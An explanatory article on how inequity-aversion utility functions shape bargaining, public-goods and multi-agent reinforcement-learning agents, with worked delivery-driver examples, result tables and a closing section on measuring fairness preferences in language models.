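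The formula for μ raises the demand if a higher demand did better or a lower one did worse. The formula for σ widens the search if a draw far from μ did better than μ or a draw close to μ did worse, and otherwise narrows it.

Suppose α = 0.6, β = 0.3, μ = 50 and σ = 5. An even split gives the proposer a utility of 50. If the automaton draws x = 55, the proposer is ahead by 10, which subtracts 3 and leaves a utility of 52. The automaton then raises μ by 0.05 × (2/5) × (5/5), to 50.02. If it draws 45 instead, the proposer is behind by 10, which subtracts 6 and leaves a utility of 39, and μ rises to 50.11. Either draw moves the proposer's average demand above half.

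### The sudden drop at rejection

This kind of automaton reliably finds a good demand when utility changes smoothly, but rejection makes utility change abruptly. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.3, the proposer's utility climbs slowly to 59.1 at a demand of $72.73 and falls to 0 for any higher demand.

The drop can cause a very large update just as the automaton is about to settle, because σ is tiny by then. If μ is just below the drop and x just above it, the update divides a utility difference of 59 by σ. With σ at its minimum and x one standard deviation from μ, a single update would move μ by about 300,000 in a game about $100. De Jong and colleagues observed values of μ around minus one million. They solved this by limiting the utility difference to at most σ in either direction, so the same update moves μ by only 0.05.

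The automaton can also get stuck above the drop. If the responder refuses both μ and x, both demands have a utility of 0, so the automaton doesn't change its demand. Replacing u(x) with the larger of u(x) and μ − x fixes this. If the responder refuses both 80 and 76, for example, the automaton assigns the demand of 76 a utility of 4 and lowers μ.

That fix relies on the designers' knowledge that a lower demand is more likely to succeed, which came from neither the Fehr-Schmidt function nor the data on people. It also doesn't help agents that start with a split somebody refuses, because they end up learning to demand nothing. The experiments therefore began with splits that everyone accepted, usually even ones. The two-player ultimatum game worked without either change, but the games with more players needed both.

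### What they learned to demand

Each experiment lasted 10,000 rounds with $100 at stake, and de Jong and colleagues ran most of them 1,000 times. When the responder could not refuse, a proposer with β = 0.7 kept $50.10 and left $49.90, while one with β = 0.3 kept everything. When the responder could refuse, the proposer with β = 0.3 kept $72.30 and left $27.70, just above the theoretical threshold of $27.27. The standard deviation was $5.50, which is large for results that should all stay above the threshold, and de Jong and colleagues do not explain it.

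In the three-player version, two players take money in turn and the last gets what is left. The average split was 41/41/18. The first player could have kept roughly two thirds without either of the others refusing. It kept less because the first two automata were learning at the same time. Both raised their demands until the last player started refusing, and after that the first could gain only if the second demanded less.

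De Jong and colleagues say that this restraint makes the agents more human, since few people exploit others fully. But with β = 0.3, the first agent would still have gained utility by taking money from the second. The even split between them came from the way the agents learned. In their review of the same work, de Jong and colleagues say they had no human data for the game with more than two players, so nobody could check the resemblance.

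The learning process also affected what the last player received, as the table shows. The threshold for 100 players follows from the same formula as the others.

| Players | Least the last player accepts | Last player's average | Average for each other player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $27.27 | $27.70 | $72.30 |
| 3 | $15.79 | $18.00 | $41.00 |
| 4 | $11.11 | $13.00 | $29.00 |
| 10 | $4.00 | $6.70 | $10.50 |
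| 100 | $0.38 | $2.20 | $0.98 |

With two players, the last one gets almost exactly the minimum, but with 100 players, the last gets nearly six times the minimum and more than twice as much as anybody else. This happens because the other 99 automata can only approximate the best demand, and the last player gets what they fail to take. No player has a stronger preference for fairness than in the smaller groups. The result with 100 players also required a learning rate ten times lower, because at the original rate the agents kept to an acceptable split in only 81% of runs. Predicting how an agent will divide money therefore requires testing the complete program, including the learning rule, rather than looking only at the utility function.

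The agents also played the Nash bargaining game, in which all players name an amount at the same time. If the amounts add up to more than the total, nobody gets anything. Otherwise, each player gets what they named. People usually settle on an even split. Two agents with the original learning rule never kept to an acceptable outcome, but with both changes they always did, and averaged $48.20 each.

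This looks like a better match with people than the ultimatum result. But any split that gave both agents at least $27.27 would have been acceptable, and in 93% of runs, groups of three or four divided the money almost evenly even without the right to refuse. The rules of the game already punish players who ask for too much. The published results include no runs with selfish agents (α = β = 0), so it is hard to tell how much the fairness function contributed.

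In the review, de Jong and colleagues describe the match with people as "more qualitative than quantitative". People vary widely in the least they will accept, but hardly anyone accepts one cent, and the agents don't accept it either. The claim is modest and fair. The 2008 experiments show that the program maximises the Fehr-Schmidt function accurately. Whether it acts like a person depends on how well the function describes people and whether people maximise it as thoroughly as the program does.

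### Why a maximiser offers the minimum

In the Fehr-Schmidt function, β measures how much a proposer dislikes being ahead. If β is below 0.5 and the proposer knows the responder's threshold, it offers exactly that amount, so proposers with β of 0.05 and 0.45 make the same offer.

At the threshold, the responder's utility is 0, the same as with no deal. When the delivery company offers Ana (α = 0.6) $27.27, the gap of $45.45 reduces her utility by 27.27, which cancels out the money. The program's utility is 59.1. Measured in the model's utilities, all of the benefit from the deal goes to the program, although the model was supposed to make the deal fair.

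The best offer depends on the other person's threshold, which the proposer rarely knows. De Jong and Tuyls point out that an even split is much safer against a human than the smallest possible offer, but is generally not the most profitable one, because many people who accept half would also accept 30%.

The CORE Econ textbook chapter *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* describes an experiment with farmers in which 89% accepted an offer of 40% of the money, but lower offers were much less likely to be accepted. Some of the difference between 40% and the threshold is therefore probably a safety margin, which a program with a good estimate of the threshold does not need.

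The 2008 proposer did not start with such an estimate. It could experiment with the same responder for thousands of rounds, and the responder never changed its rule. To find Ana's limit this way, a delivery company would have to make her some offers she refuses, and it would lose a job each time. If she realised the program was learning from her, she might also start refusing $30, just as people training an AI in Treiman and colleagues' experiments refused offers they would otherwise have accepted. The program would then learn a higher threshold than her α implies.

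### The cost of a wrong estimate

Suppose the company estimates Ana's α at 0.6 and offers her $27.27. If it has underestimated and her α is really 1, she needs at least $33.33 and refuses, so the company loses the $72.73 it expected to keep. If it has overestimated and her α is really 0.3, she would have accepted $18.75, so the company has overpaid by $8.52, less than an eighth of what it loses when she refuses.

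If both values are equally likely, the in-between offer is the worst of the three:

| Offer | Chance that Ana accepts | Company's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| $18.75 | 50% | $40.63 |
| $27.27 | 50% | $36.36 |
| $33.33 | 100% | $66.67 |

The middle offer is more than Ana needs if her α is 0.3 but not enough if it is 1. The company should offer $33.33 if it thinks the chance that her α is 1 is above about 18%.

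The same reasoning works for a range of thresholds. Suppose the company knows only that the smallest share Ana accepts lies between a and b, both below half, and that every value in between is equally likely. She accepts an offer of s with probability (s − a)/(b − a), so the company's expected share is

(1 − s)(s − a) / (b − a)

This keeps rising until s reaches (1 + a)/2, which is at least half. Since b is below half, the best offer is b, which is enough to satisfy Ana even if her threshold is at the top of the range.

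A company that doesn't know much about Ana therefore has a selfish reason to treat her well. If her threshold could be anywhere from 10% to 40%, the best offer on a $100 job is $40. If test games narrow the range to between 25% and 30%, the best offer falls to $30. In their review, de Jong and colleagues suggest estimating α and β from a few test games with the people an agent will deal with. Better estimates would help the agent avoid refusals, but they would also let it pay those people less.

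### A mixed population

A company that deals with many drivers has to make offers without knowing each one's α. In Fehr and Schmidt's four-type distribution, for example, 30% of responders accept any offer, 30% need at least a quarter of the money, 30% need at least a third and 10% need at least four ninths. Economists dispute how well these types describe people, although Nunnari and Pozzi note that others have used the distribution as a benchmark for policy recommendations.

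A proposer who knows these percentages but not the type of the responder multiplies the utility of each split by the chance of acceptance:

(chance of acceptance) × [(1 − s) − β(1 − 2s)]

Only the four thresholds and an even split need checking, since any other offer below half gives away more than necessary. A selfish proposer (β = 0) offers a third, which is worth 0.9 × 0.667 = 0.600, compared with 0.556 for four ninths. With β = 0.25, the two offers are worth 0.525 and 0.528, so the proposer slightly prefers four ninths. According to Fehr and Schmidt, proposers switch from a third to four ninths at β = 0.235. A proposer with β = 0.6 offers half.

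With 30%, 30% and 40% of proposers in these groups, the average offer is 43.3%. This is close to the 40.4% that Oosterbeek and colleagues found in their collection of experiments, but it is not independent support for the theory, because Fehr and Schmidt chose the shares of β to match the offers people make. The refusals are more informative, because the model predicts too few of them. In this population, only the toughest tenth of responders refuse, and only when offered a third, so 3% of all games end in refusal, compared with the roughly 16% that Oosterbeek and colleagues found. Real proposers apparently know less about responders than the model assumes, or use what they know less well.

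The company could derive a rule from this population in at least four ways. The table shows the results on a $100 job, with offers in whole dollars and refused jobs counted as $0 in the averages.

| Rule | Offer | Drivers who accept | Company's average | Driver's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | $34 | 90% | $59.40 | $30.60 |
| Pick a human type at random and offer what it would | $34, $45 or $50 | 97% | $54.32 | $42.68 |
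| Maximise profit above a $40 minimum | $45 | 100% | $55.00 | $45.00 |
| Split equally | $50 | 100% | $50.00 | $50.00 |

The $40 minimum leads the company to offer $45, because one driver in ten would refuse $40 and nobody refuses $45. The company keeps an average of $55 a job by offering $45, compared with $54 by offering $40. A minimum of $30 would have no effect, because the company would offer $34 anyway. The lowest whole-dollar minimum that raises the offer to $45 is $39. Compared with having no minimum, raising the offer to $45 costs the company $4.40 a job and gives drivers an extra $14.40 on average. Of that $14.40, $9.90 is higher pay for drivers who would have accepted $34, and $4.50 comes from jobs that would otherwise have fallen through.

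Picking a human type at random matches the way people in this population make offers, so it's a good choice for a simulation or for a program that trains people to negotiate. As a rule for paying drivers, it leaves both sides worse off than the $40 minimum does, because it includes the low offers that some drivers refuse. It also pays Ana $34 on one day and $50 on another for the same work. Offers vary in a group of human proposers because the proposers are different people, but a company using one program would have a hard time explaining such differences.

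That comparison depends on the assumed population. In Fehr and Schmidt's two-type version, maximising profit already leads to an offer of $40, so the $40 minimum changes nothing. Copying people by picking a type at random gives the company $56 and drivers $44 on average, which is better for drivers and worse for the company than maximising profit.

The equal split needs no estimate of α, which is a major advantage when the makeup of the population is uncertain. An offer of $34 earns the company more than an equal split only if at least 76% of drivers accept it, and more than an offer of $45 only if at least 84% do. If the toughest type made up 30% of drivers instead of 10%, and the type that needs a third made up only 10%, 70% would accept $34. The company would then keep $46.20 on average, less than it would keep by splitting every job equally.

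Knowing each driver's type would increase the company's profit much more than any of these rules. The company would offer each driver $1, $25, $34 or $45, depending on type, and nobody would refuse. Its average would rise from $59.40 to $77.50, while the drivers' average would fall from $30.60 to $22.50. The same thing happened in the test games on a smaller scale. If the company aims only to maximise its profit, better data on what drivers consider unfair reduce their pay. With the $40 minimum in place, the same data could lower an offer from $45 to $40 but no further.

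A program that learned by trial and error might not find the offers in the table. De Jong and colleagues gave all their agents the same α and β, and expected very similar results if each agent had its own values. That's plausible when a proposer faces the same responder every time. If the responder changes from round to round, a selfish proposer's average profit has several peaks, including one at an offer of about 44% and a more profitable one at about 33%. The automaton is guaranteed to find a peak, but not necessarily the highest. Starting from an even split, it would reach the peak at 44% first and might stay there. The drivers would then get better offers because the program had missed the most profitable one, and a better algorithm could later lower those offers.

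### A test, a punishment and a way out

De Jong and Tuyls later developed a general template that works with different utility functions and different games. An agent built on it makes three comparisons:

- To test whether an interaction is fair, it compares its utility with u⁰, the utility it would have if it stayed out. If its utility is lower than u⁰, the agent counts as exploited.
- To decide whether to punish, it checks whether paying a small amount to reduce another agent's reward by a larger amount would increase its own utility.
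- To decide whether to withdraw, it checks whether it expects a utility below u⁰ from dealing with a particular agent.

An interaction among n agents is fair with an error margin of ε if at most εn of them are exploited. With ε = 0.1, a deal among 100 agents still counts as fair if ten are exploited. For the ultimatum game, De Jong and Tuyls set ε to 0, so no agent may be exploited.

Even then the standard is low. An offer of $27.27 to Ana is fair by this definition, although it leaves her no better off than having no job. So are offers of $6 to Ben (α = 0.06) and $1 to a driver with α = 0. The definition helps predict whether an agent will stay in a deal, but most people mean more than that when they call a deal fair.

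The result also depends on what happens when someone stays out. Suppose Ana and two other drivers can share a $100 job. If the job needs all three, staying out gives everybody nothing, and she needs at least $15.79. But if the other two can do the job without her and earn $50 each, staying out gives her a utility of −30 because she is behind both of them. Taking part for no pay also gives her −30, so an offer of nothing passes the test. De Jong and Tuyls avoid this problem because in their games nobody earns anything if one agent stays out. A designer using the template in a market where work goes ahead without those who refuse it would need a different test.

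In the ultimatum game, the template gave much the same results as the 2008 agents. In one three-player run of 2,000 games, the last player needed only about five refusals to keep the other two from pushing it below its threshold.

The public goods game used a different utility function, an agent's own reward minus the other agent's. Agents played in pairs, and each could contribute up to $10. The game multiplied contributions by 1.5 and divided them equally, so each dollar contributed returned 75 cents to the contributor. This function is an odd description of preferences because it makes being ahead good, whereas a positive β makes it bad. De Jong and Tuyls based it on their finding that inequity-averse agents punish anyone who contributes less than they do, and the function does identify which agent contributed less.

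Punishing every low contributor would not work, however. Suppose an agent contributes $2 and its neighbour contributes $8. Raising the contribution to $3 costs the agent 25 cents. If the neighbour imposes a $3 fine for any contribution below its own, the agent pays the fine either way and has no reason to contribute more. De Jong and Tuyls therefore made the chance of punishment depend on the difference between the two contributions. The neighbour fines the agent with probability 0.6 at $2 and 0.5 at $3, so contributing the extra dollar saves 30 cents in expected fines, 5 cents more than it costs. With these settings, the incentive disappears if the fine is $2.50 or less. The resulting cooperation therefore depends on a number the designers chose themselves rather than took from experiments with people.

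The agents belonged to a network in which most had few neighbours and some had many. In some experiments, an agent could also withdraw from a neighbour that contributed less than it did and connect to one of that neighbour's own neighbours. The probability of withdrawing again grew with the difference in contributions. De Jong and Tuyls used withdrawal only together with punishment, because an agent that loses a partner gets no signal that it should have contributed more.

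Each population contained equal numbers of three kinds of agents. One kind always contributed $10, another started by contributing nothing, and the third started at around $7, like typical people. Without withdrawal, the average contribution reached about $9, but a quarter of neighbouring pairs still contributed noticeably different amounts. With withdrawal, the average was higher and nearly all neighbours agreed, although agents changed partners after fewer than 1% of games. Populations of 50 and 500 gave almost the same results.

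The most useful experiments varied the number of agents that always contributed the full $10. Without any of these agents, the population settled at $7, the starting level of the agents modelled on people. If agents could not withdraw, the others rose above $7 only when about 40% of the population always contributed $10. If they could withdraw, a small percentage was enough for full cooperation. Punishment and withdrawal thus raised contributions to the highest level that enough agents already practised, a level the designers determined when they chose the agents.

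The agents also had a built-in willingness to punish. They learned how much to contribute, but they could not learn to leave the punishing to others, which is how cooperation breaks down in many evolutionary models. The results therefore apply to systems where someone can make sure that enough agents keep punishing.

Withdrawal is easier to arrange in the delivery market, because a driver only needs another source of work. Suppose a rival company reliably offers drivers $40 out of $100 for the same kind of job. In the template, u⁰ rises from 0 to the utility of the rival's offer, which is 28 for Ana and 38.8 for Ben. Both will now reject any offer below $40 from the first company, because a smaller share of the same total gives them less utility whatever their α. Without the rival, a program that knew their thresholds would offer Ana $28 and Ben $6.

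## Fairness terms as rewards in longer learning tasks

The 2008 bargaining agents received their whole payoff at the end of each round, so the Fehr-Schmidt function could always be applied to a finished division. Many tasks have no such rounds. A warehouse robot collects rewards throughout the day, and what it does in the morning may not reduce the other robots' rewards until the afternoon. Reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, can handle such tasks, but the fairness formula has to change before it can become part of the reward.

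### Comparing rewards that arrive at different times

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, made the change that later work builds on. Suppose two agents each eat an apple worth 1, one at step 10 and the other at step 12. A formula that compares rewards step by step finds inequality at both steps, although the agents are doing equally well. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each agent a running total that fades:

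eⱼ(t) = γλ · eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t)

Here rⱼ(t) is agent j's reward at step t. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count slightly less, and λ sets how quickly old rewards fade. The totals replace the payoffs in the Fehr-Schmidt function, so that among n agents, agent i learns from the modified reward

uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − [α / (n − 1)] · Σ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − [β / (n − 1)] · Σ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0)

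The 2018 paper has the wrong subscripts in the last sum. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) give the correct version, shown above, in *Fairness over Equality*. Their experiments use γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, so a total keeps 89% of its value from one step to the next. An apple eaten at step 10 still counts for 0.79 at step 12, and the two agents look nearly equal.

### Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues tested the modified reward in two games with five agents each. In Cleanup, the agents collect apples from a field. Apples grow only if a body of water elsewhere on the map stays fairly clean, and the water fills with waste unless an agent leaves the field to clean it, which earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples. The probability that an empty spot regrows an apple is 5% per step with at least three apples nearby, 0.5% with one, and zero with none, so agents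 that strip a patch destroy it for everybody. In both games, an agent can fine another, which takes 1 from its own reward and 50 from the target's.

Selfish agents did badly in both games. In Cleanup, when all five agents in a group were averse to being ahead, two of them came to clean steadily and the group collected many apples. Cleaning is the quickest way for an agent to reduce its lead, since it grows apples for the others. Aversion to being behind did not help, because a fine makes free riding less attractive without making cleaning more attractive.

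Harvest gave the opposite result. Aversion to being ahead helped only a little, while aversion to being behind helped a lot, even when only one agent in five had it. That agent fined the ones that took too much, and they learned to take less. The fines took away a lot of reward, though, and Hughes and colleagues describe the cooperation as "grossly inefficient".

They also delayed the fairness term so that it reached the agents well after the behaviour that caused it, and the benefit disappeared. This suggests that the term helps largely by giving agents early feedback. An agent has trouble learning that eating an apple now means fewer apples hundreds of steps later, but it learns quickly from an immediate penalty. Fehr and Schmidt used α and β to describe what people care about, but in these games the weights also compensate for the learning algorithm's difficulty with delayed consequences.

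The paper comes closest to checking its agents against people in a set of small games modelled on the dictator game. Two agents sit in separate rooms with apples, and one has a button. Agents averse to being ahead pressed it to send apples to the other room, even when this could only reduce their own total. Agents averse to being behind pressed a button that destroyed a richer agent's apples and gained them nothing. People do both, but the games do not show whether the agents gave or destroyed as much as people would.

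### What happened to α and β

Hughes and colleagues tried a range of weights and got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. At face value, the agents' weight on being behind (α) is more than ten times the human average that Nunnari and Pozzi estimated, and their weight on being ahead (β) is less than a sixth of the human average. A person with α = 5 would refuse any offer below 45% of the money in the ultimatum game.

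The scales differ, however, because the same gap reduces an agent's reward at every step until the gap fades. At Demir and colleagues' rate of fading, a lead of one apple reduces an agent's reward by β × (1 + 0.891 + 0.891² + …), or about 9.2β in total, if the agent stays ahead. The table applies the same multiplier to each pair of weights, assuming the 2018 agents' totals faded at the same rate.

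| Source of the weights | α | β | α × 9.2 | β × 9.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues, best results | 5 | 0.05 | 46 | 0.46 |
| Demir and colleagues, Harvest | 3 | 0.05 | 28 | 0.46 |
| Demir and colleagues, a coin-collecting game | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| People in one-shot games (Nunnari and Pozzi) | 0.467 | 0.331 | – | – |

By this calculation, the 2018 weight on being ahead is quite close to the human average, but the weight on being behind is about a hundred times too large. A designer who copied the human β of 0.331 directly into the modified reward would create an agent that loses about 3 for every apple it eats while ahead, when the apple is worth only 1. Something similar seems to have happened in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), where agents given a strong penalty for being ahead in a version of Cleanup stopped eating.

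Rescaling could solve the problem of units, but the larger problem is how researchers choose the weights. Demir and colleagues searched for the values that worked best in each game, which is why their α is 60 times larger in Harvest than in the coin game. People's weights also vary between games, but nobody measured these values in people. Hughes and colleagues hoped that human biases would help agents handle complex tasks "in a human-like way". The shape of the formula still comes from research on people, but designers now adjust the weights until the agents cooperate.

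Dizaji (2024), in *A Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Study of Evolution of Communication and Teaching*, estimates the formula's α and β, rather than choosing them, from the rewards of simulated agents that gather materials, build houses and pay taxes under different forms of government. He found some evidence that agents became more averse to being ahead under the most collectivist government, but calls his results tentative. His estimates summarise how rewards developed in a simulation and, like the weights that Hughes and colleagues picked, are not evidence about human citizens.

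### When one agent can produce more

A more basic objection is that equal rewards may be the wrong target. Suppose Ana delivers parcels by bicycle and Ben by van, and each is paid $2 a parcel. In an hour of equally hard work, Ana delivers 5 parcels and Ben 15, so she earns $10 and he earns $30. Ana's program uses the Fehr-Schmidt function with α = 0.6, so the $20 gap lowers its utility to 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −2.

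Now suppose the program can book a loading bay that Ana doesn't need. If it does, Ana makes one fewer delivery an hour and Ben makes six fewer, so they earn $8 and $18. The program's utility rises to 8 − 6 = 2. It therefore books the bay every time, although both drivers earn less and customers get 13 parcels an hour instead of 20.

Many people would accept the original gap because Ben delivers three times as many parcels. They might object if the company had handed out the vans by lottery, or if Ana had asked for one and been turned down. The plain formula treats all these cases alike.

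Demir and colleagues make three changes to deal with unequal agents. First, they measure each agent's running total against its own range:

êᵢ = (eᵢ − lowest eᵢ so far) / (highest eᵢ so far − lowest eᵢ so far)

If Ana's range is $0 to $10 and Ben's is $0 to $30, both score 1 after a normal hour, and the formula gives a gap of zero. After the program books the bay, Ana scores 0.8 and Ben 0.6, so the program has lost $2 and gained nothing. Another change multiplies each agent's α and β by φ (phi), which lets a designer hold stronger agents to a higher standard. The last change lets agents work with limited information. Each agent sees the scores of agents within view and gets older estimates of the others' scores from agents it meets.

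They tested all three together in versions of two games. In Coins, a red and a blue agent pick up coins of both colours, and taking a coin of the other agent's colour reduces that agent's reward by 2. In the unequal version, one agent earns 0.5 per coin and the other 1.5, with the reduction scaled to match. The unequal Harvest has ten agents, half earning 0.5 per apple and half 1.5, and any agent can remove another from the game for 25 steps. In other versions, rewards were equal but one kind of agent had more powerful actions. The baselines were selfish learners, the 2018 version of inequity aversion, and social value orientation, which steers an agent towards a chosen ratio between its own rewards and everyone else's.

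In the unequal Coins game, selfish agents took every coin they could reach and averaged a return of about zero. Plain inequity aversion helped somewhat, while the corrected version led both agents to collect only their own coins. In Harvest, plain inequity aversion penalised the low earners so heavily that they stopped moving. Standing still only widens the gap, so the formula gives them no incentive to do so. Perhaps the penalty obscured the small reward for each apple. With social value orientation, the low earners singled out the high earners for removal, another form of the loading-bay trick. The corrections stopped this targeting. Demir and colleagues ran every method ten times and present the results mainly as learning curves. They tested the three changes together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

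Their case for the correction rests on an analogy with taxes, where a flat sum weighs more heavily on the poor. The analogy is a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't show that people would call the corrected outcome fair. The correction also makes an agent that has always had poor opportunities look as well off as one that has had good ones, because the range depends on what an agent has earned *so far*. A driver who has never earned more than $10 an hour, for example, gets a perfect score at $10. In the authors' illustration, one of two prisoners serves five extra years whatever either of them does, because of an earlier conviction, and the correction makes their situations identical. Some people would say that the conviction justifies the extra years, and others that it doesn't, but the corrected formula can no longer represent that disagreement.

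### Adding altruism

Inequity aversion also gives agents no reason to value a larger total. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combine a concern for the other agent's rewards with a concern for equality. For two agents, the utility is

u = [w · (own return)^ρ + (1 − w) · (other's return)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where w is the weight on the agent's own return (Wei and colleagues call it α). At ρ = 1 this is a weighted average, and inequality doesn't matter. As ρ falls, an uneven pair of returns counts for less than an even one with the same average. The formula uses the rewards that follow an action, whereas Hughes and colleagues' running totals look back at rewards already received.

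Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents in a hard version of Cleanup, where half of all cleaning attempts fail. Their baselines were selfish agents, agents that maximised the group's average reward, and inequity-averse agents. The results over ten runs were as follows, with equality measured on a scale where 1 means identical rewards.

| Agents | Total reward per step | Equality | Runs in which both cleaned |
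|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness combined | 0.31 | 0.77 | 9 |
| Group average | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Selfish | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0 |

The agents that maximised the group's average reward produced more than the selfish ones, but one agent did all the cleaning and the other ate nearly all the apples. Wei and colleagues then varied altruism and concern for equality separately. More altruism led to more cleaning, and more concern for equality spread the cleaning more evenly. In Harvest, the agents that combined the two also scored highest, at 0.72 against 0.58 for the next best, but this comparison used a single random seed, so the result could be partly luck.

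The weights that worked best do not resemble typical human preferences. In both games w was 0.3, so each agent weighted the other's return more than twice as heavily as its own. If asked to divide a fixed sum, an agent with the Cleanup settings (ρ = 0.2) would keep about 26%, and one with the Harvest settings (ρ = 0.6) would keep about 11%. Few people in dictator games give away half or more. Two of these agents do well together because each looks after the other, but a selfish partner could very easily exploit either one.

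### Without seeing what others earn

All these formulas need other agents' rewards, which a program outside a simulation can rarely observe. Ana's program might record fifteen stops by Ben's van but have no data on what he earns or what the money is worth to him. Mohamed and colleagues let each agent learn a model of its own rewards and apply it to the behaviour it observes in others. If eating an apple gave the agent a reward of 1, it assumes that every other agent also gets 1 for eating an apple.

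Some of their agents also add a look-ahead, an estimate of what the other agent's position will be worth later. This matters in Cleanup because an agent that has just been cleaning has earned nothing yet but will soon have apples to eat. Without the look-ahead, an inequity-averse agent treats the cleaning agent as far behind.

The experiments used eight fresh runs per setting. They covered Cleanup with five agents, Harvest with seven, and Escape Room, where three of five agents must each lose 1 point of reward to pull a lever so that the other two can leave and earn 10 each. The table gives the group's total return in each game and, for Cleanup, the lowest return of any agent.

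| Agents | Escape Room | Cleanup | Poorest in Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | −0.3 | 248 | 5 | 211 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards (the 2018 agent) | 17 | 964 | 96 | −1,935 |
| Inequity-averse, estimates and look-ahead | 17 | 1,353 | 252 | 271 |
| Altruistic, true rewards | 17 | 1,530 | 0 | 657 |
| Altruistic, estimates | 15.7 | 1,286 | 83 | 416 |

In Cleanup, the inequity-averse agents did better with estimates than with true rewards. The look-ahead, rather than having less information, explains this advantage. Mohamed and colleagues report that it doubled the group's return, so the estimates alone would have produced roughly 680, less than the true rewards did. When agents could see only part of the map, the look-ahead misled them and their cooperation collapsed.

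In the newer experiment, the 2018 agent's average total in Harvest was far below zero, even though Hughes and colleagues had found that aversion to being behind worked well there. Only fines could have pushed the total that low. The 95% interval is very wide (±4,576), so the average is a poor guide to a typical run, but it does suggest that the earlier success depends on the training setup.

The most productive agents in Cleanup were also the least equal. The two poorest altruistic agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. The inequity-averse agents with the look-ahead each took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. In Escape Room, the same three agents took the loss for the lever every time. Adding a record of who had been ahead in earlier episodes got the agents to share the job, but reduced the total from 17 to about 13.

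An even outcome doesn't prove that a fairness term produced it. In Harvest, a control that rescaled each agent's own reward, without using any information about the others, had the highest score on a measure that combines production with equality. Estimating others' rewards from one's own also has a limit when agents value the same thing differently. When two of the five Cleanup agents valued apples at 2 instead of 1, they still ate about as many as the rest and ended up with about twice the return. People might or might not want to give more apples to those who value them more, and the agents' behaviour can't show which.

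### Cooperation with strangers

In all of these experiments, agents played only with other agents that had trained alongside them. No person judged whether two cleaners and three eaters is a fair arrangement, or whether a fine of 50 apples is a reasonable response to a player who eats faster than the rest. The results also do not show how people would treat the agents. Hughes and colleagues call their agents that avoid being ahead "quite exploitable", and a human player could discover this and take advantage of them.

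Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, analyses mathematically when caring about others leads to cooperation. He does not train agents or compare algorithms. His players play a prisoner's dilemma once, and each values their own payoff plus the other's payoff multiplied by a weight, *a*. In one of his examples, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets −2 and the other gets 2.

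A player who is sure that the other will cooperate gets 1 + a from cooperating and 2 − 2a from defecting, so an a of one third is enough. A player who is sure that the other will defect gets −2 + 2a from cooperating and 0 from defecting, and needs an a of 1. In between, a player who puts the chance of cooperation at q needs

a ≥ (2 − q) / (2 + q)

If people's values of a are spread evenly between one third and 1, and the fear of being exploited outweighs the temptation to exploit, the same population can settle into either of two stable states, with everybody cooperating or everybody defecting. The players care about each other equally in both states, and only their expectations differ. When the temptation is greater, there is a single outcome. For example, with payoffs of 5 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 10 for exploiting and 0 for being exploited, about 57% cooperate. In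 that case, expecting cooperation makes people less likely to cooperate, since they have more to gain by defecting.

Doubt can also prevent cooperation. In the first example, a player with a = 0.5 cooperates only if she thinks the other player has at least a two-thirds chance of cooperating. She may estimate that chance at 75%, but if she distrusts her estimate enough to plan for a chance below two thirds, she defects. Hashidate shows that this happens when her confidence falls below a certain level, even if her original estimate was right.

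The theory has some loose support from experiments with people. Hashidate cites one by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini in which cooperation rose from 23% to 60% as the payoff for mutual cooperation rose from 3 to 6. He doesn't present this as a test of multiple outcomes, and many other theories predict the same rise.

Agents that train together for millions of steps can learn what to expect from each other, but a person meeting one of them for the first time has not had that chance. A designer can make a program give more weight to other people's payoffs without changing what those people expect it to do. With Hashidate's payoffs, the player with a = 0.5 would defect against a program that always cooperates if she thought it was only 50% likely to cooperate.

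## Fairness in agents built on language models

The learning agents of 2008 and 2018 started with no behaviour towards others, so their designers added a fairness term. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, already reproduces a good deal of what people write about sharing money. Companies then train it further on people's ratings of its answers. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) suspect in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* that this later training, which rewards helpful and harmless answers, is why one model favours others over itself. A delivery company that builds its program on a language model therefore has to measure the model's existing behaviour before deciding what to change.

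### Running the games on a model

Researchers describe a game in the prompt and ask for an answer in a fixed format. One prompt in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the model a responder in a game over $100 and asks for the smallest whole-dollar offer it would accept. By the threshold formula, an answer of $24 implies an α of about 0.46, and $1 implies about 0.01. Other researchers show the model one offer at a time and count how often it accepts. They usually ask 50 or 100 times, each in a new conversation, because the answers vary.

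Experiments with language models involve no real money, and this may matter more than it does in experiments with people. Lu and colleagues told GPT-4o that each point was worth 50 cents. Raising the value to $5,000 did not change its choices, whereas people accept unfair offers more often as the stakes rise.

The story around the game may also affect how an agent plays. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out a test that changes the story but keeps the choices and payoffs the same. A delivery company, for example, would need a similar test because its program will negotiate over parcels, not play a "dictator game".

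### An α that doesn't match the refusals

In November 2025, Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, used the ultimatum game to estimate that Google's Gemma-7B had an α (the weight on being behind) of about 0.454 and a β (the weight on being ahead) of about 0.542. They say people usually put more weight on being behind, but the estimates Nunnari and Pozzi collected don't support this. They also describe the model's α as much lower than human values, though it is very close to Nunnari and Pozzi's average.

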